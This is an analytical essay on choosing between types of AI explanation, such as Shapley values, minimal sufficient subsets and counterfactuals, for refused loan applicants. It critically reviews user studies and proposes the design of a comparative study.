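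United States credit law instead requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the "principal reasons" for its decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* compares this approach with counterfactuals and finds that both leave considerable power with businesses. Someone still has to decide what makes a reason a principal one, because the phrase can describe more than one type of explanation. If the principal reasons are the features that added most to the estimate, the refused applicant's are missed payments, debt and, to a much lesser extent, income. If they are the features that were enough for the refusal, income is not among them.

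### Sharing the choice

There are several ways to give users some control without leaving everything to them or to the provider.

| Design | What the user decides | What others decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default with alternatives | Whether to switch to another type | The type that appears first | Most people may never switch |
| Question first | What she wants to know | Which type answers each question | The system may misread the question |
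| Two types every time | Which one to rely on | Which two to show | She may use only the one she likes |
| Type fixed by a regulator | Nothing | The type, for every provider | It may not answer her question |

A default makes the fewest demands on the user. It should be the type people have performed best with, since the experiment with plates of food showed that preference can be a poor guide. But if the lender sets the default, it effectively chooses for everyone who doesn't switch. It would be safer for an independent body to set the default, once someone has run the necessary tests.

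MetaExplainer, the system built by Chari and colleagues, instead chooses the type of explanation based on the user's question. A language model first turns the question into a form that a computer can process and assigns it to one of five types of explanation. The system then runs an explainer suited to that type, such as SHAP for a question that contrasts one outcome with another, or a counterfactual explainer for a question about what would change the result. Finally, a language model puts the output into ordinary sentences.

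In tests on a model that predicts diabetes, the first stage was often wrong. The part that identifies the features and values in a question had an F1 score of only 59%. In the last stage, the written explanations scored only 25% for faithfulness to the material they were supposed to summarise. The 70% faithfulness figure in the paper's abstract refers to the explainers' output before a language model rewrites it. The language models dated from the first half of 2024, and newer ones may do much better. But an applicant who gets a fluent answer to a slightly different question will struggle to notice the error.

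Chari and colleagues also asked 20 students and researchers who work with AI to rate the explanations. More than 90% responded positively on trust and curiosity, while 67% felt that the system met their overall needs. These are opinions from people with technical training, so they don't show that the system picked the right type of explanation or that its answers improved anyone's decisions. An earlier system, TalkToModel, also answers questions in ordinary language. According to Chari and colleagues, it offers four types of explanation and relies on fixed rules, which limit the questions it can handle.

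"Why was I refused?" can mean "How much did each fact count?" or "Which facts were enough to refuse me?", so even a system that never misread a question would contain a hidden choice. MetaExplainer's designers decided in advance that contrastive questions get a SHAP explanation, and a user who has never heard of Shapley values won't know that another answer was possible. A better system would ask her which of the two she means, in those plain words.

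Always showing two types of explanation avoids some of these problems, and a lender required to print both cannot leave out the less convenient one. But readers may rely on their favourite, as the people interviewed by Xuan and colleagues tended to do. The two explanations would also need a sentence connecting them, such as "Your income raised your risk score, but we would have refused you even with a typical income."

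A regulator could prevent selection more firmly by fixing the type for all lenders, which would also let applicants compare explanations from different lenders. The rule would have to fix the baseline and the value function too, or lenders would follow it and still give explanations that can't be compared. Bordt and colleagues cite a warning by Edwards and Veale that a legal right to explanations could create a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply but the people affected gain nothing. A fixed type carries this risk if the regulator chooses one that answers a question few applicants have.

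For loans, a combination seems better than any one of these designs, although nobody has tested it in the research described here. Every refused applicant could automatically receive the facts about her that the lender used and at least one change that would have led to acceptance, as the EU ruling suggests. She could then pick further questions from a short list. An outside body would decide which type of explanation answers each question, and the lender would have to apply that decision without first looking at the results. A hospital and its doctors, whose interests are more alike, could try several types and choose one themselves. Developers need no such protection, because they can run as many explainers as they like.

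## What have user studies found about which type helps?

The default type of explanation should be the one people perform best with. Researchers measure performance in two main ways. Some ask people to predict what a model will return, which tests simulatability. Others give people a task to do with the model's help and count how often they get it right. Doing well on such a task requires appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Participants in Lundberg and Lee's study only divided up the credit for a result, so the study didn't measure performance in either way.

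Experiments that seem to compare types of explanation often compare different formats for the same content, or several explainers of one type. If such an experiment finds no difference, we learn little about the choice between a Shapley explanation and a minimal sufficient subset. None of the experiments below compares those two directly.

### Weights against rules

The closest comparison is between LIME, which gives each feature a weight, and Anchors, which gives a rule about features that should be enough for the prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both, along with three other methods, on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students took part twice, making 39 tests in all. In each test, the student had to predict whether a neural network would classify film reviews as positive, or people in census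 data as earning more than $50,000 a year.

Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test. In the first, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the second, students saw a case, the model's prediction for it and an edited version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, so students could not succeed just by working out the true answer.

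The table shows how many percentage points students gained once they had explanations. The first two rows and the last two rows divide the same answers in different ways.

| Answers counted | Accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Census data | 70.7% | +11.3 | +5.0 |
| New cases | 69.7% | +5.7 | +0.9 |
| Edited cases | 63.1% | +5.3 | +5.7 |

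Only the gain of 11.3 points was statistically significant. The two gains in that row each have a margin of error of almost nine points, so the 6-point difference between them has a margin of about 12 and does not show that LIME is better than Anchors for census data. Some conditions had as few as three complete tests. Of the other methods, only the one that compared each case with a typical example had a significant effect, raising accuracy on edited cases by 9.5 points. Hase and Bansal tested 20 changes across both ways of dividing the answers and found two significant results, where about one would be expected by chance.

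Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME scored higher than Anchors on both reviews (4.8 against 3.9) and census data (5.4 against 5.0). But the ratings did not predict who would benefit. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. They point out that this does not rule out a link. Still, a lender could not safely choose a type by asking customers which explanation they find most revealing.

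Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, ran a similar test with 23 crowd workers, again on census data. MaNtLE is a language model that takes about ten cases and writes an if-then rule describing how another model treats them. The table shows how often the workers' predictions of the other model's output got better or worse after they read an explanation.

| Explanation | Improved | Worsened |
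|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15% | 38% |
| Anchors | 19% | 31% |
| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% |

LIME and Anchors both did more harm than good here, and Anchors did slightly less harm. Menon and colleagues give no significance test for these shares, and with so few workers the gap between LIME and Anchors could easily be due to chance. MaNtLE's lead is much larger, but its own developers ran the test. MaNtLE also had an advantage unrelated to the choice between weights and rules, because a rule written for a group of cases is more likely to cover a new case than an explanation of a single prediction is.

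LIME helped in one experiment and harmed in the other, even though both used census data. Participants' knowledge of the explanation method may be part of the reason. Hase and Bansal gave their students a screening test on the method and excluded two who did badly. In a survey by Menon and colleagues, 25 students struggled to understand LIME's scores and gave it an average rating of 2.16 out of 5. However, the two experiments also used different models and numbers of features, so the comparison is only suggestive.

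### Imperfect stand-ins

LIME is a neighbourhood explainer in Camburu's sense, but its weights are not Shapley values. For example, the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." scores 0.9. If LIME fitted its linear model to all eight combinations of "nice", "very" and "good" and counted them equally, the weights would be 0.375, 0.125 and 0.425. These are close to the Shapley values of 0.367, 0.117 and 0.417, but the linear model would also include a constant of 0.1, so it would predict 1.025 for the full review. LIME normally counts altered inputs more heavily if they are close to the original. If it counted only the closest ones, its weights would approach the effects of deleting one word at a time, which are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so "nice" would get no credit, as in a minimal sufficient subset.

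An anchor is a rule under which the model will probably give the same prediction while the other features vary, whereas the minimal sufficient subsets in the film reviews had to reproduce the score with the other words blanked out. An anchor also usually preserves only the predicted class rather than the exact score. If any score above zero counts as positive, "nice" alone is enough to make the review positive and could be its anchor, but the minimal sufficient subset for the score of 0.9 is {very, good}.

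Hase and Bansal showed users LIME explanations as five features with weights, together with the constant, the total and the model's predicted output, but showed Anchors explanations as a rule. Any difference in users' performance could therefore come from the type of explanation, the particular explainer or the layout.

The stand-ins do share some weaknesses with the types they represent. One of the reviews read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The model classified it as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Students had to predict the output for a version that replaced this word with "teary" and changed two others. An anchor describes what happens while its condition holds, so it did not help after "bittersweet" was replaced. LIME did not help either, because it gave tiny weights to all five words it listed, including the three that changed.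 The model's output switched to negative. After students had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

### Judging loan applications

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added counterfactual explanations to the comparison. Its 179 participants, most of whom had no experience of explainable AI, decided whether to accept four loan applications based on records from a Dutch lender. A model's predictions were right for two applications and wrong for the other two. Participants decided once after seeing the prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Each person saw explanations from only one method, either LIME, Anchors or DiCE (which generates counterfactuals).

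Chae and colleagues found that people who saw counterfactuals made an average of 0.31 more correct decisions out of four than they had before, a statistically significant improvement. The changes with LIME and Anchors were not significant. These results support counterfactuals less strongly than they seem to, because the study did not test the groups against each other. People who saw LIME explanations also improved, by about 0.2 correct decisions, so the two gains differ by only about 0.1.

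Participants' beliefs about the model's accuracy also mattered. Chae and colleagues told half of them that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate, although everyone saw the same predictions. The gain from counterfactuals was 0.45 in the group told 63% and a non-significant 0.15 in the group told 96%. People who think a model is nearly always right may have little reason to study its explanations. In every group, participants agreed with an average of about three or more of the four predictions, even though two were wrong.

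Participants rated rules the most satisfying and counterfactuals the least. In the experiment with plates of food, people also preferred a type that did not help them most. The study's design also limits what it can show about lending. With only four applications, a type can do well because it happens to suit one of them. The researchers also added features such as income and credit score to the lender's records and generated half of the values at random, so an explanation could draw attention to a fact unrelated to the outcome.

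Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on stock trading in which rules and feature importance both improved decisions, but only when the AI was accurate. A follow-up with text and images found that the effect of each type depended on the kind of data. So even direct comparisons have not found one type that is consistently better.

### Fraud analysts at work

The studies so far used students, crowd workers or survey participants. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues studied three professional fraud analysts reviewing real card payments to an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally the data and score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an explainer for models built from decision trees. All three explainers produce feature attributions, and the analysts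 saw the six largest contributions in the same layout each time, so the experiment varied the explainer but not the type or format of explanation.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, but made four main changes to make the design more realistic.

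- They used the actual rate of fraud in these transactions, 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had raised it to 50%.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. Each such case counted as an extra ten minutes.
- Some explanations listed features picked at random, or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- The main measure was regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, and blocking a legitimate one costs $80.

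| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds, 2024 | Regret, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
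| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2021, analysts made their slowest and most accurate decisions with the data alone. In 2024, their decisions with the data alone were still the slowest but were the least accurate. The change in the rate of fraud probably explains much of this reversal. When analysts with only the data flagged a transaction as fraudulent, they were right about 70% of the time in 2021 and 31% of the time in 2024. In both experiments they approved more transactions once they could see the score. This lowers accuracy if most of the transactions they would otherwise flag are fraudulent, and raises it if most are legitimate.

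Accuracy is a poor measure here because, in the second experiment, approving every transaction would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than the analysts achieved with any kind of help. Looking at only accuracy or only regret would also give the wrong impression of LIME, which ranked best on accuracy and worst on regret, although it did not differ significantly from the score alone on either measure.

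Jesus and colleagues reported in 2021 that analysts were not significantly more accurate with any explainer than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that study as crediting the explainers with a significant gain in accuracy, and call their own conclusions drastically different. The two experiments' findings on the value of explanations are closer than the later paper suggests. The new design added evidence that explanations slowed the analysts. Compared with the score alone, SHAP added about 16 seconds per transaction and TreeInterpreter about 14. Roughly six seconds of the SHAP delay come from the extra time counted for cases passed to a senior colleague.

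When explanations showed random or irrelevant features, analysts noticed that the explanations were poor and reported less confidence in their decisions than with the real explainers. Yet their decisions were about as good. If real attributions do no better than random ones, the choice of explainer matters little. However, analysts saw SHAP first and the random and irrelevant features last, when they might have learned to ignore explanations altogether, which weakens the comparison.

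The study could also have missed small effects, because Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points. Three analysts also cannot represent the whole profession. The explainers did differ in some ways. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one of them appeared in almost 90% of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide quickly.

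Some trials with professionals cannot show whether explanations add anything to a model's predictions. In one described by Amarasinghe and colleagues, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, with or without a model and its SHAP explanations. The system appeared to help, but nobody saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the benefit might have come entirely from the prediction.

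### Doctors and combined explanations

Camburu suggested that users might benefit from having both of her types of explanation together. The nearest test with professionals is a later study of which she was the last author, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). In it, 85 doctors and medical students who could read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists reviewed chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. Each saw 80 images, in four sets of 20, and judged whether a condition suggested by the system was present. One set came with no explanation, one with a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, one with a written explanation, and one with both. The system was right in 70% of cases.

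Written explanations made participants rely on the system too much. Adding a heat map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful of the three kinds of explanation. Participants believed they were working with four different AI systems, so their opinion of one kind of explanation was less likely to affect how they used another. The order of the sets was random.

Three radiologists had also rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. Explanations full of errors made participants do worse when the system was right, and medically sound explanations made them more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led participants towards that mistake. In another, poor explanations helped them see that the system was wrong.

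These results support combining explanations in general more than they support Camburu's particular combination. A heat map is a kind of attribution, but the written explanations were medical arguments by a language model trained on radiologists' reports, and could be convincing without describing how the system reached its prediction. A minimal sufficient subset would not persuade people in the same way, and they might not need a heat map to correct it.

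Hase and Bansal had tried a different combination, with much less success. They showed students LIME, Anchors, a similar example and a small change that would reverse the prediction, all together. Accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points for reviews and 0.3 for census data. Neither gain was significant, although students rated the combination among the best. Four explanations may have been too much to take in. The tasks also differed, because the students had to predict a model's output and the doctors had to decide whether to believe it.

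### Formats and other kinds of support

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 people to adjust a simulated machine until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg. An optimisation program suggested settings that needed correcting. Everyone cooked three eggs with only these suggestions, then three more with an explanation of which settings to adjust. The explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, with the same advice in each case, so only the format varied.

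Chakraborty and colleagues report that participants succeeded with 29% of the eggs without explanations and 54% with them. The three formats did not differ significantly in success or in the number of attempts needed. They also report that explanations did not increase overall task load in any format. Since the eggs without explanations always came first, some of the improvement may be due to practice. This doesn't affect the comparison between formats, which is fairly convincing for this task. But all participants received the same type of explanation, so the result is compatible with the view that type matters.

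*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students that compared more varied kinds of support. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% unaided, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the answer and rose after the explanation.

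In the second experiment, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, solved similar puzzles. The group without AI got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the probability the AI gave to each option. They got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences among them. The heat map was made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how the output changed. The written explanations came from a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been too poor to help, since that model solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles used in the first experiment.

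The third experiment used reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, and here the kind of support made a large difference.

| Support for the 80 students | Overall accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
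| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI was right on 60% of the questions, so only the students who saw its explanations did better than they would have by always accepting its answers. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and error correction, so one is probably a mistake. The gap in accuracy is still large for groups of 20.

It does not follow that written explanations are the best type for describing a model. An argument for an answer to a reasoning question tells the student about the question itself, and she can check each step, whereas a Shapley explanation or a minimal sufficient subset describes only how a model used its input. The third experiment shows that the content of an explanation can matter a great deal, but it does not test the differences in content between Camburu's types.

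### Two readings of the null results

These findings could mean that the type of explanation hardly matters. In several experiments, people seem to have acted mainly on the prediction. On the visual puzzles, showing the AI's answer raised accuracy, and adding an explanation raised it no further. The fraud analysts did as well with random features as with SHAP. If people do not use the content of an explanation when they decide, changing its type cannot improve their decisions.

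The experiments may instead have been unsuited to finding a difference between explanation types. The next table shows what each experiment varied and what people had to do.

| Study | What differed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Type and format | Predicted a model's output |
| Menon and colleagues | Type and format | Predicted a model's output |
| Chae and colleagues | Type and format | Judged loans in a survey |
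| Jesus and colleagues | Explainer only | Their usual work, on past payments |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Explainer only, plus fake explanations | Their usual work, on past payments |
| Kayser and colleagues | Text, heat map or both | Judged X-rays in an online study |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Format only | Adjusted a simulated egg cooker |
| Cohen and colleagues | Kind of support | Solved puzzles and test questions |

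The three experiments that compared weights with rules all used proxy tasks instead of the decisions people would really make. The two experiments in which professionals did their usual work compared only attribution methods. The null result from the fraud analysts is therefore strong evidence that switching between LIME and SHAP would help little, but it provides almost no evidence about sufficient subsets or counterfactuals.

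The tasks also rarely matched the questions each type of explanation answers. Most of the decision studies tested whether people could tell that a prediction was wrong. A faithful explanation may not reveal this, because a model can reach a wrong prediction in a way that looks sensible. None of these studies put participants in the position of the refused applicant, who wants to know which facts were enough for the refusal or what would change the decision.

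Averaging can also hide a difference between explanation types. Suppose people have to predict how the score of 0.7 for "The movie was good, it was actually nice." will change when a word is deleted. Deleting "good" leaves the score unchanged, as the subset {nice} implies, whereas the Shapley value of 0.3 suggests a drop. If "nice" is deleted, the subset no longer applies, while the Shapley value of 0.4 correctly suggests a drop but exaggerates its size. Each type helps with one deletion, so a test that averages over both might find them equal. Hase and Bansal's results for edited cases, +5.3 for LIME and +5.7 for Anchors, are consistent with such a hidden difference, but also with the type making no difference.

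None of the experiments varied whether participants knew the assumptions behind their explanations, so Camburu's proposal, which is about informed users, remains untested. But informing users might not be enough. Hase and Bansal checked that students understood the method and still found few benefits. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, understanding the tool did not seem to help either.

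The second reading better describes what these experiments can show about Camburu's types, but it gives no reason to think that choosing between them would help anyone. The first reading may still be right for users who already have a prediction and little time. The fraud analysts instead wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and they wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant data so that they could work faster.

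## What would a study have to measure to show which type helps most?

Camburu called for a study of how much people benefit from neighbourhood explanations, pointwise explanations, and both together, but none of the experiments above was that study. She did not say what would count as a benefit. Researchers have to decide this first, because the ranking of the types can change with the measure.

### Measures that can disagree

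Researchers have proposed nearly 250 properties for judging explainable AI. A speaker at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, found them in 160 publications, according to *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly. Five outcomes matter most for Camburu's study.

| Outcome | What participants do | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation | People like this type, or feel that they understand it |
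| Simulatability | Predict the model's output for a new or altered case | People know how the model behaves |
| Decision accuracy | Make a decision that has a right answer | People decide better |
| Appropriate reliance | Decide before and after seeing the model's advice | People can tell when to follow the model |
| Time | Work at their own pace | People decide faster |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that when fraud analysts saw explanations, they said they were sure of their decision over 10 percentage points more often than when they saw only the model's score, but their decisions were no better.

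Simulatability can differ from accuracy because someone may perfectly predict the outputs of a bad model. An explanation that helps a doctor predict the model's output for a patient doesn't necessarily help her notice that the output is wrong.

Accuracy and reliance can differ too. In a hypothetical study, people have to choose between two answers, with a model's advice and one of two types of explanation.

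| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| People follow the model when it is right | 95% | 85% |
| People overrule the model when it is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy if the model is right in 80% of cases | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the model is right in 60% of cases | 65% | 75% |

The types tie or B wins by ten points, depending on how many of the model's mistakes the study includes. Researchers should therefore include a realistic share of mistakes and report the first two rows separately. Stumpf and colleagues plan to do both in a study of nurses who decide which patient gets an intensive care bed, using a model that is right 80% of the time.

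Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. The model's score made the fraud analysts more accurate but barely reduced the revenue they lost, because it mainly stopped them from blocking legitimate purchases, a mistake that costs less than approving fraudulent ones.

What a study should measure depends on whom the explanation is meant to help. For an auditor, Stumpf and colleagues prioritize actual understanding of the system and explanations that are faithful, stable and cover many cases, and they consider decision performance and reliance irrelevant. For a refused loan applicant, the most relevant outcome is the quality of her next decision, with each mistake weighted by how much it harms her. Simulatability is also worth measuring, since it may show why one type led to better decisions. Satisfaction can't show which type helps, but researchers need to measure it to find out whether people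 prefer the type that helps them.

### From a use to a decision problem

"Helps the applicant" is still too vague to test. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define the value of an explanation as how much it improves a specified decision.

Suppose the refused applicant finds a mistake in the lender's record and must decide whether to contest the refusal. Contesting takes effort, and it works only if the lender's model would approve the application once the mistake is corrected.

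- The actions are to contest or to let the matter drop.
- The state is the fact she doesn't know, namely whether the model would accept the corrected record.
- The utility is a score for each combination: say 1 for a successful challenge, 0 for a failed one, and 0.3 for letting it drop.
- The prior is how common each state is. Suppose a correction would reverse 40% of such refusals.

Guo and colleagues then ask how well an ideal reasoner could do with some piece of information *v*, if she always took the action with the best expected score:

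*R_V = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ]*,

where *u(a, s)* is the utility of action *a* in state *s*. With nothing but the prior, she should always contest, for an average of 0.4. With the full record of every case, and complete knowledge of how such cases turn out, she would contest only when it works. That averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Real people fall somewhere between. Suppose that, without an explanation, they contest 80% of the refusals they could reverse and 30% of the others. Their average score is 0.47, and an ideal reasoner who knew only their decisions could not score higher. With an explanation, they contest 90% of the refusals they could reverse and 20% of the others, and their average score rises to 0.516. The framework's three values are as follows.

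| Value of the explanation | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal reasoner with the features and one with only the prior | 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18 |
| Human-complementary | An ideal reasoner with the features and one who knows only people's unaided decisions | 0.58 − 0.47 = 0.11 |
| Behavioural | Real people with and without the explanation | 0.516 − 0.47 = 0.046 |

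A gain of 0.046 is about 40% of the 0.11 that was available, so it is larger than it looks by itself. If people had already scored 0.57 unaided, even a perfect explanation could have added only 0.01, and a study would probably have found no difference between types. Researchers can estimate the first two values before they show anyone an explanation, and drop a task that leaves too little room for improvement.

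The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value if people without explanations do worse than someone who knows only the prior. Guo and colleagues regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the prior might have helped them as much as the explanations did.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

The theoretic value is the same for every type of explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because she could work out anything in it herself. If she has all the features the model used, the prediction adds nothing either.

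Real people can still benefit, because an explanation may do work for them they would otherwise do badly or not at all. A sufficient subset and Shapley values could help them to different degrees simply because one is easier to use. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers an explanation assumes that people are not fully rational.

That conclusion is too strong in the loan applicant's case. The ideal reasoner in the proof knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related. When the question is what the lender's model would do, this amounts to knowing the model. The applicant doesn't know the model and couldn't work it out by reasoning alone.

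If the reader is unsure which model is in use, the type of explanation can matter even to a perfect reasoner. Take the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice.", which scores 0.7, and three models that could have produced the score:

- the original model, which returns 0.6 for "good" alone;
- the earlier alternative, which needs both words to reach 0.7;
- a model that ignores "good", and returns 0.7 whenever "nice" is present and 0 otherwise.

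The original model and the one that needs both words have the same Shapley values but different minimal sufficient subsets. The model that ignores "good" has the same minimal sufficient subsets as the original, but its Shapley values differ. The next table shows how often a perfect reasoner would be right if she knew that one of two models was in use and considered them equally likely.

| Possible models | Question | With Shapley values | With the subset |
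|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or needs both words | Does deleting "good" change the score? | 50% | 100% |
| Original, or ignores "good" | Does the score stay above 0.5 without "nice"? | 100% | 50% |

The proof is correct for the single known model it assumes, but the example suggests a check. For each case they plan to use, researchers can calculate how well a perfect reasoner who doesn't know the model would do with each type of explanation. If the two results are equal, any difference in how well real participants do with the two types must come from how easily they can use them. Otherwise, one type also contains more of the answer.

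### What the framework found in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from two published experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the second, people judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive, and they saw one of four types of explanation: an explanation of the likelier answer, an explanation of both answers, whichever of these two the system selected, or an expert's explanation. The table shows how much each type of explanation changed accuracy.

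| Task | Explanation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Important words highlighted | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Books | Likelier answer | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Books | Both answers | 0 (−1 to 1.4) |
| Books | System selects | +1 (0 to 2) |
| Books | Expert | 0 (−1 to 1) |
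| Beer | Likelier answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Beer | Both answers | −2 (−3 to −1) |
| Beer | System selects | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Beer | Expert | 0 (−1 to 1) |

The framework explains the contrast between the tasks. People are poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so explanations had room to help. Most people can tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations gave them almost no useful information that they weren't already using. Guo and colleagues argue that an analysis beforehand would have predicted the null result.

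Their results on deceptive reviews are weaker evidence that the content of an explanation matters. Highlighting random words helped almost as much as highlighting important ones, and the intervals overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely. Without the random condition, the whole ten-point gain might have seemed to come from showing people which words the model used.

Guo and colleagues compared explainers without any participants, using the task of deciding whether to do a biopsy based on chest X-rays and a model's prediction. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or a quarter of what an ideal reasoner could score from the prior alone. On their own, examples of similar patients contained more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, but each explanation contained much less than the X-ray. Guo and colleagues warn that such a ranking may not match how well the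 explanations work in practice.

They also tested an alignment audit, in which an auditor looks for a harmful bias in how a model was trained. They trained two small language models, only one of them on toxic comments, and the auditor had to judge whether the toxic model had generated a given piece of text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can describe in words. Each explanation listed between one and five of the most important patterns.

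| Patterns listed | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| 2 | 0 (−1 to 7) |
| 3 | +2 (1 to 3) |
| 4 | +3 (2 to 4) |
| 5 | +4 (3 to 5) |

The auditor kept improving with the fourth and fifth patterns, although an ideal reasoner would have gained almost nothing from them. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions of the patterns. Only the instructions that listed patterns told it to act as a security analyst, but this difference probably didn't cause the improvement, since listing one pattern produced none. The five lists are one type of explanation at five lengths, although Guo and colleagues call them different types. The test demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about human auditors or Camburu's types.

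They advise running a pilot without explanations first. The pilot shows what people already get right, so researchers can choose a task on which people could still improve, and explanations that could help them do so.

### The groups to compare

To answer Camburu's question, a study needs at least four groups of people, all of whom see the model's prediction. One group gets no explanation, one gets Shapley values, one gets a minimal sufficient subset, and one gets both. Half of the people in each group that gets an explanation should also get the two sentences about its assumptions, so that the study can show whether informed users do better.

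The result for random highlighting is a good reason to add a group whose explanations list features at random, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did.

The study then has to repeat everything for at least two uses to show whether the best type of explanation depends on the use. For the refused applicant, the uses could be the following.

| | Contesting | Improving |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | One fact in the record is wrong | She wants to reapply in six months |
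| Actions | Contest the refusal or let it drop | Pick one of four changes, each with a stated cost |
| State | Whether the model would accept the corrected record | Which changes would get her accepted |
| Utility | 1 for success, 0 for failure, 0.3 for letting it drop | 1 for a loan, minus the cost of the change |

A sufficient subset seems better suited to contesting, because it shows whether the other facts were enough for a refusal. Shapley values seem better suited to improving, because they show where the most points came from. However, the worked examples and tests above give reason to doubt that people can use them this way. The reverse finding would be just as informative.

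This makes eight groups for each use: six that get a real explanation, one that gets a random explanation and one that gets none. A lender would probably want to add counterfactuals. Researchers would have to make sure the counterfactual is not one of the four changes on offer, or the explanation would give participants the answer.

Each person should be in only one group. Otherwise, someone who has learned how the model works from a sufficient subset might use that knowledge when she gets Shapley values. Stumpf and colleagues plan to use the same arrangement with nurses.

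### Cases, layout and a model with known workings

Shapley values and sufficient subsets often pick out the same features. If they do so in most of a study's cases, the study will find no difference between the two types, even if one helps more where they differ. Researchers should use cases on which the types differ, and separately count how common such cases are among real applications. If one type improves decisions by 5 points where the types differ, but they differ for only one applicant in ten, the average gain is half a point.

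Averages can also hide effects that cancel each other out, as with the two deletions from the film review. Stumpf and colleagues recommend analysing the answers to individual questions about understanding instead of only adding them up, and a study comparing types of explanation should do the same.

The layout should be the same for every type of explanation, or the study will also be comparing layouts, such as charts with sentences. One solution is a table that always lists the applicant's facts in the same order. A second column shows either the number of points each fact added or the words "part of what was enough" and "not needed". People who get both types see both columns. The researchers also need a rule for predictions with several minimal sufficient subsets, such as showing all of them.

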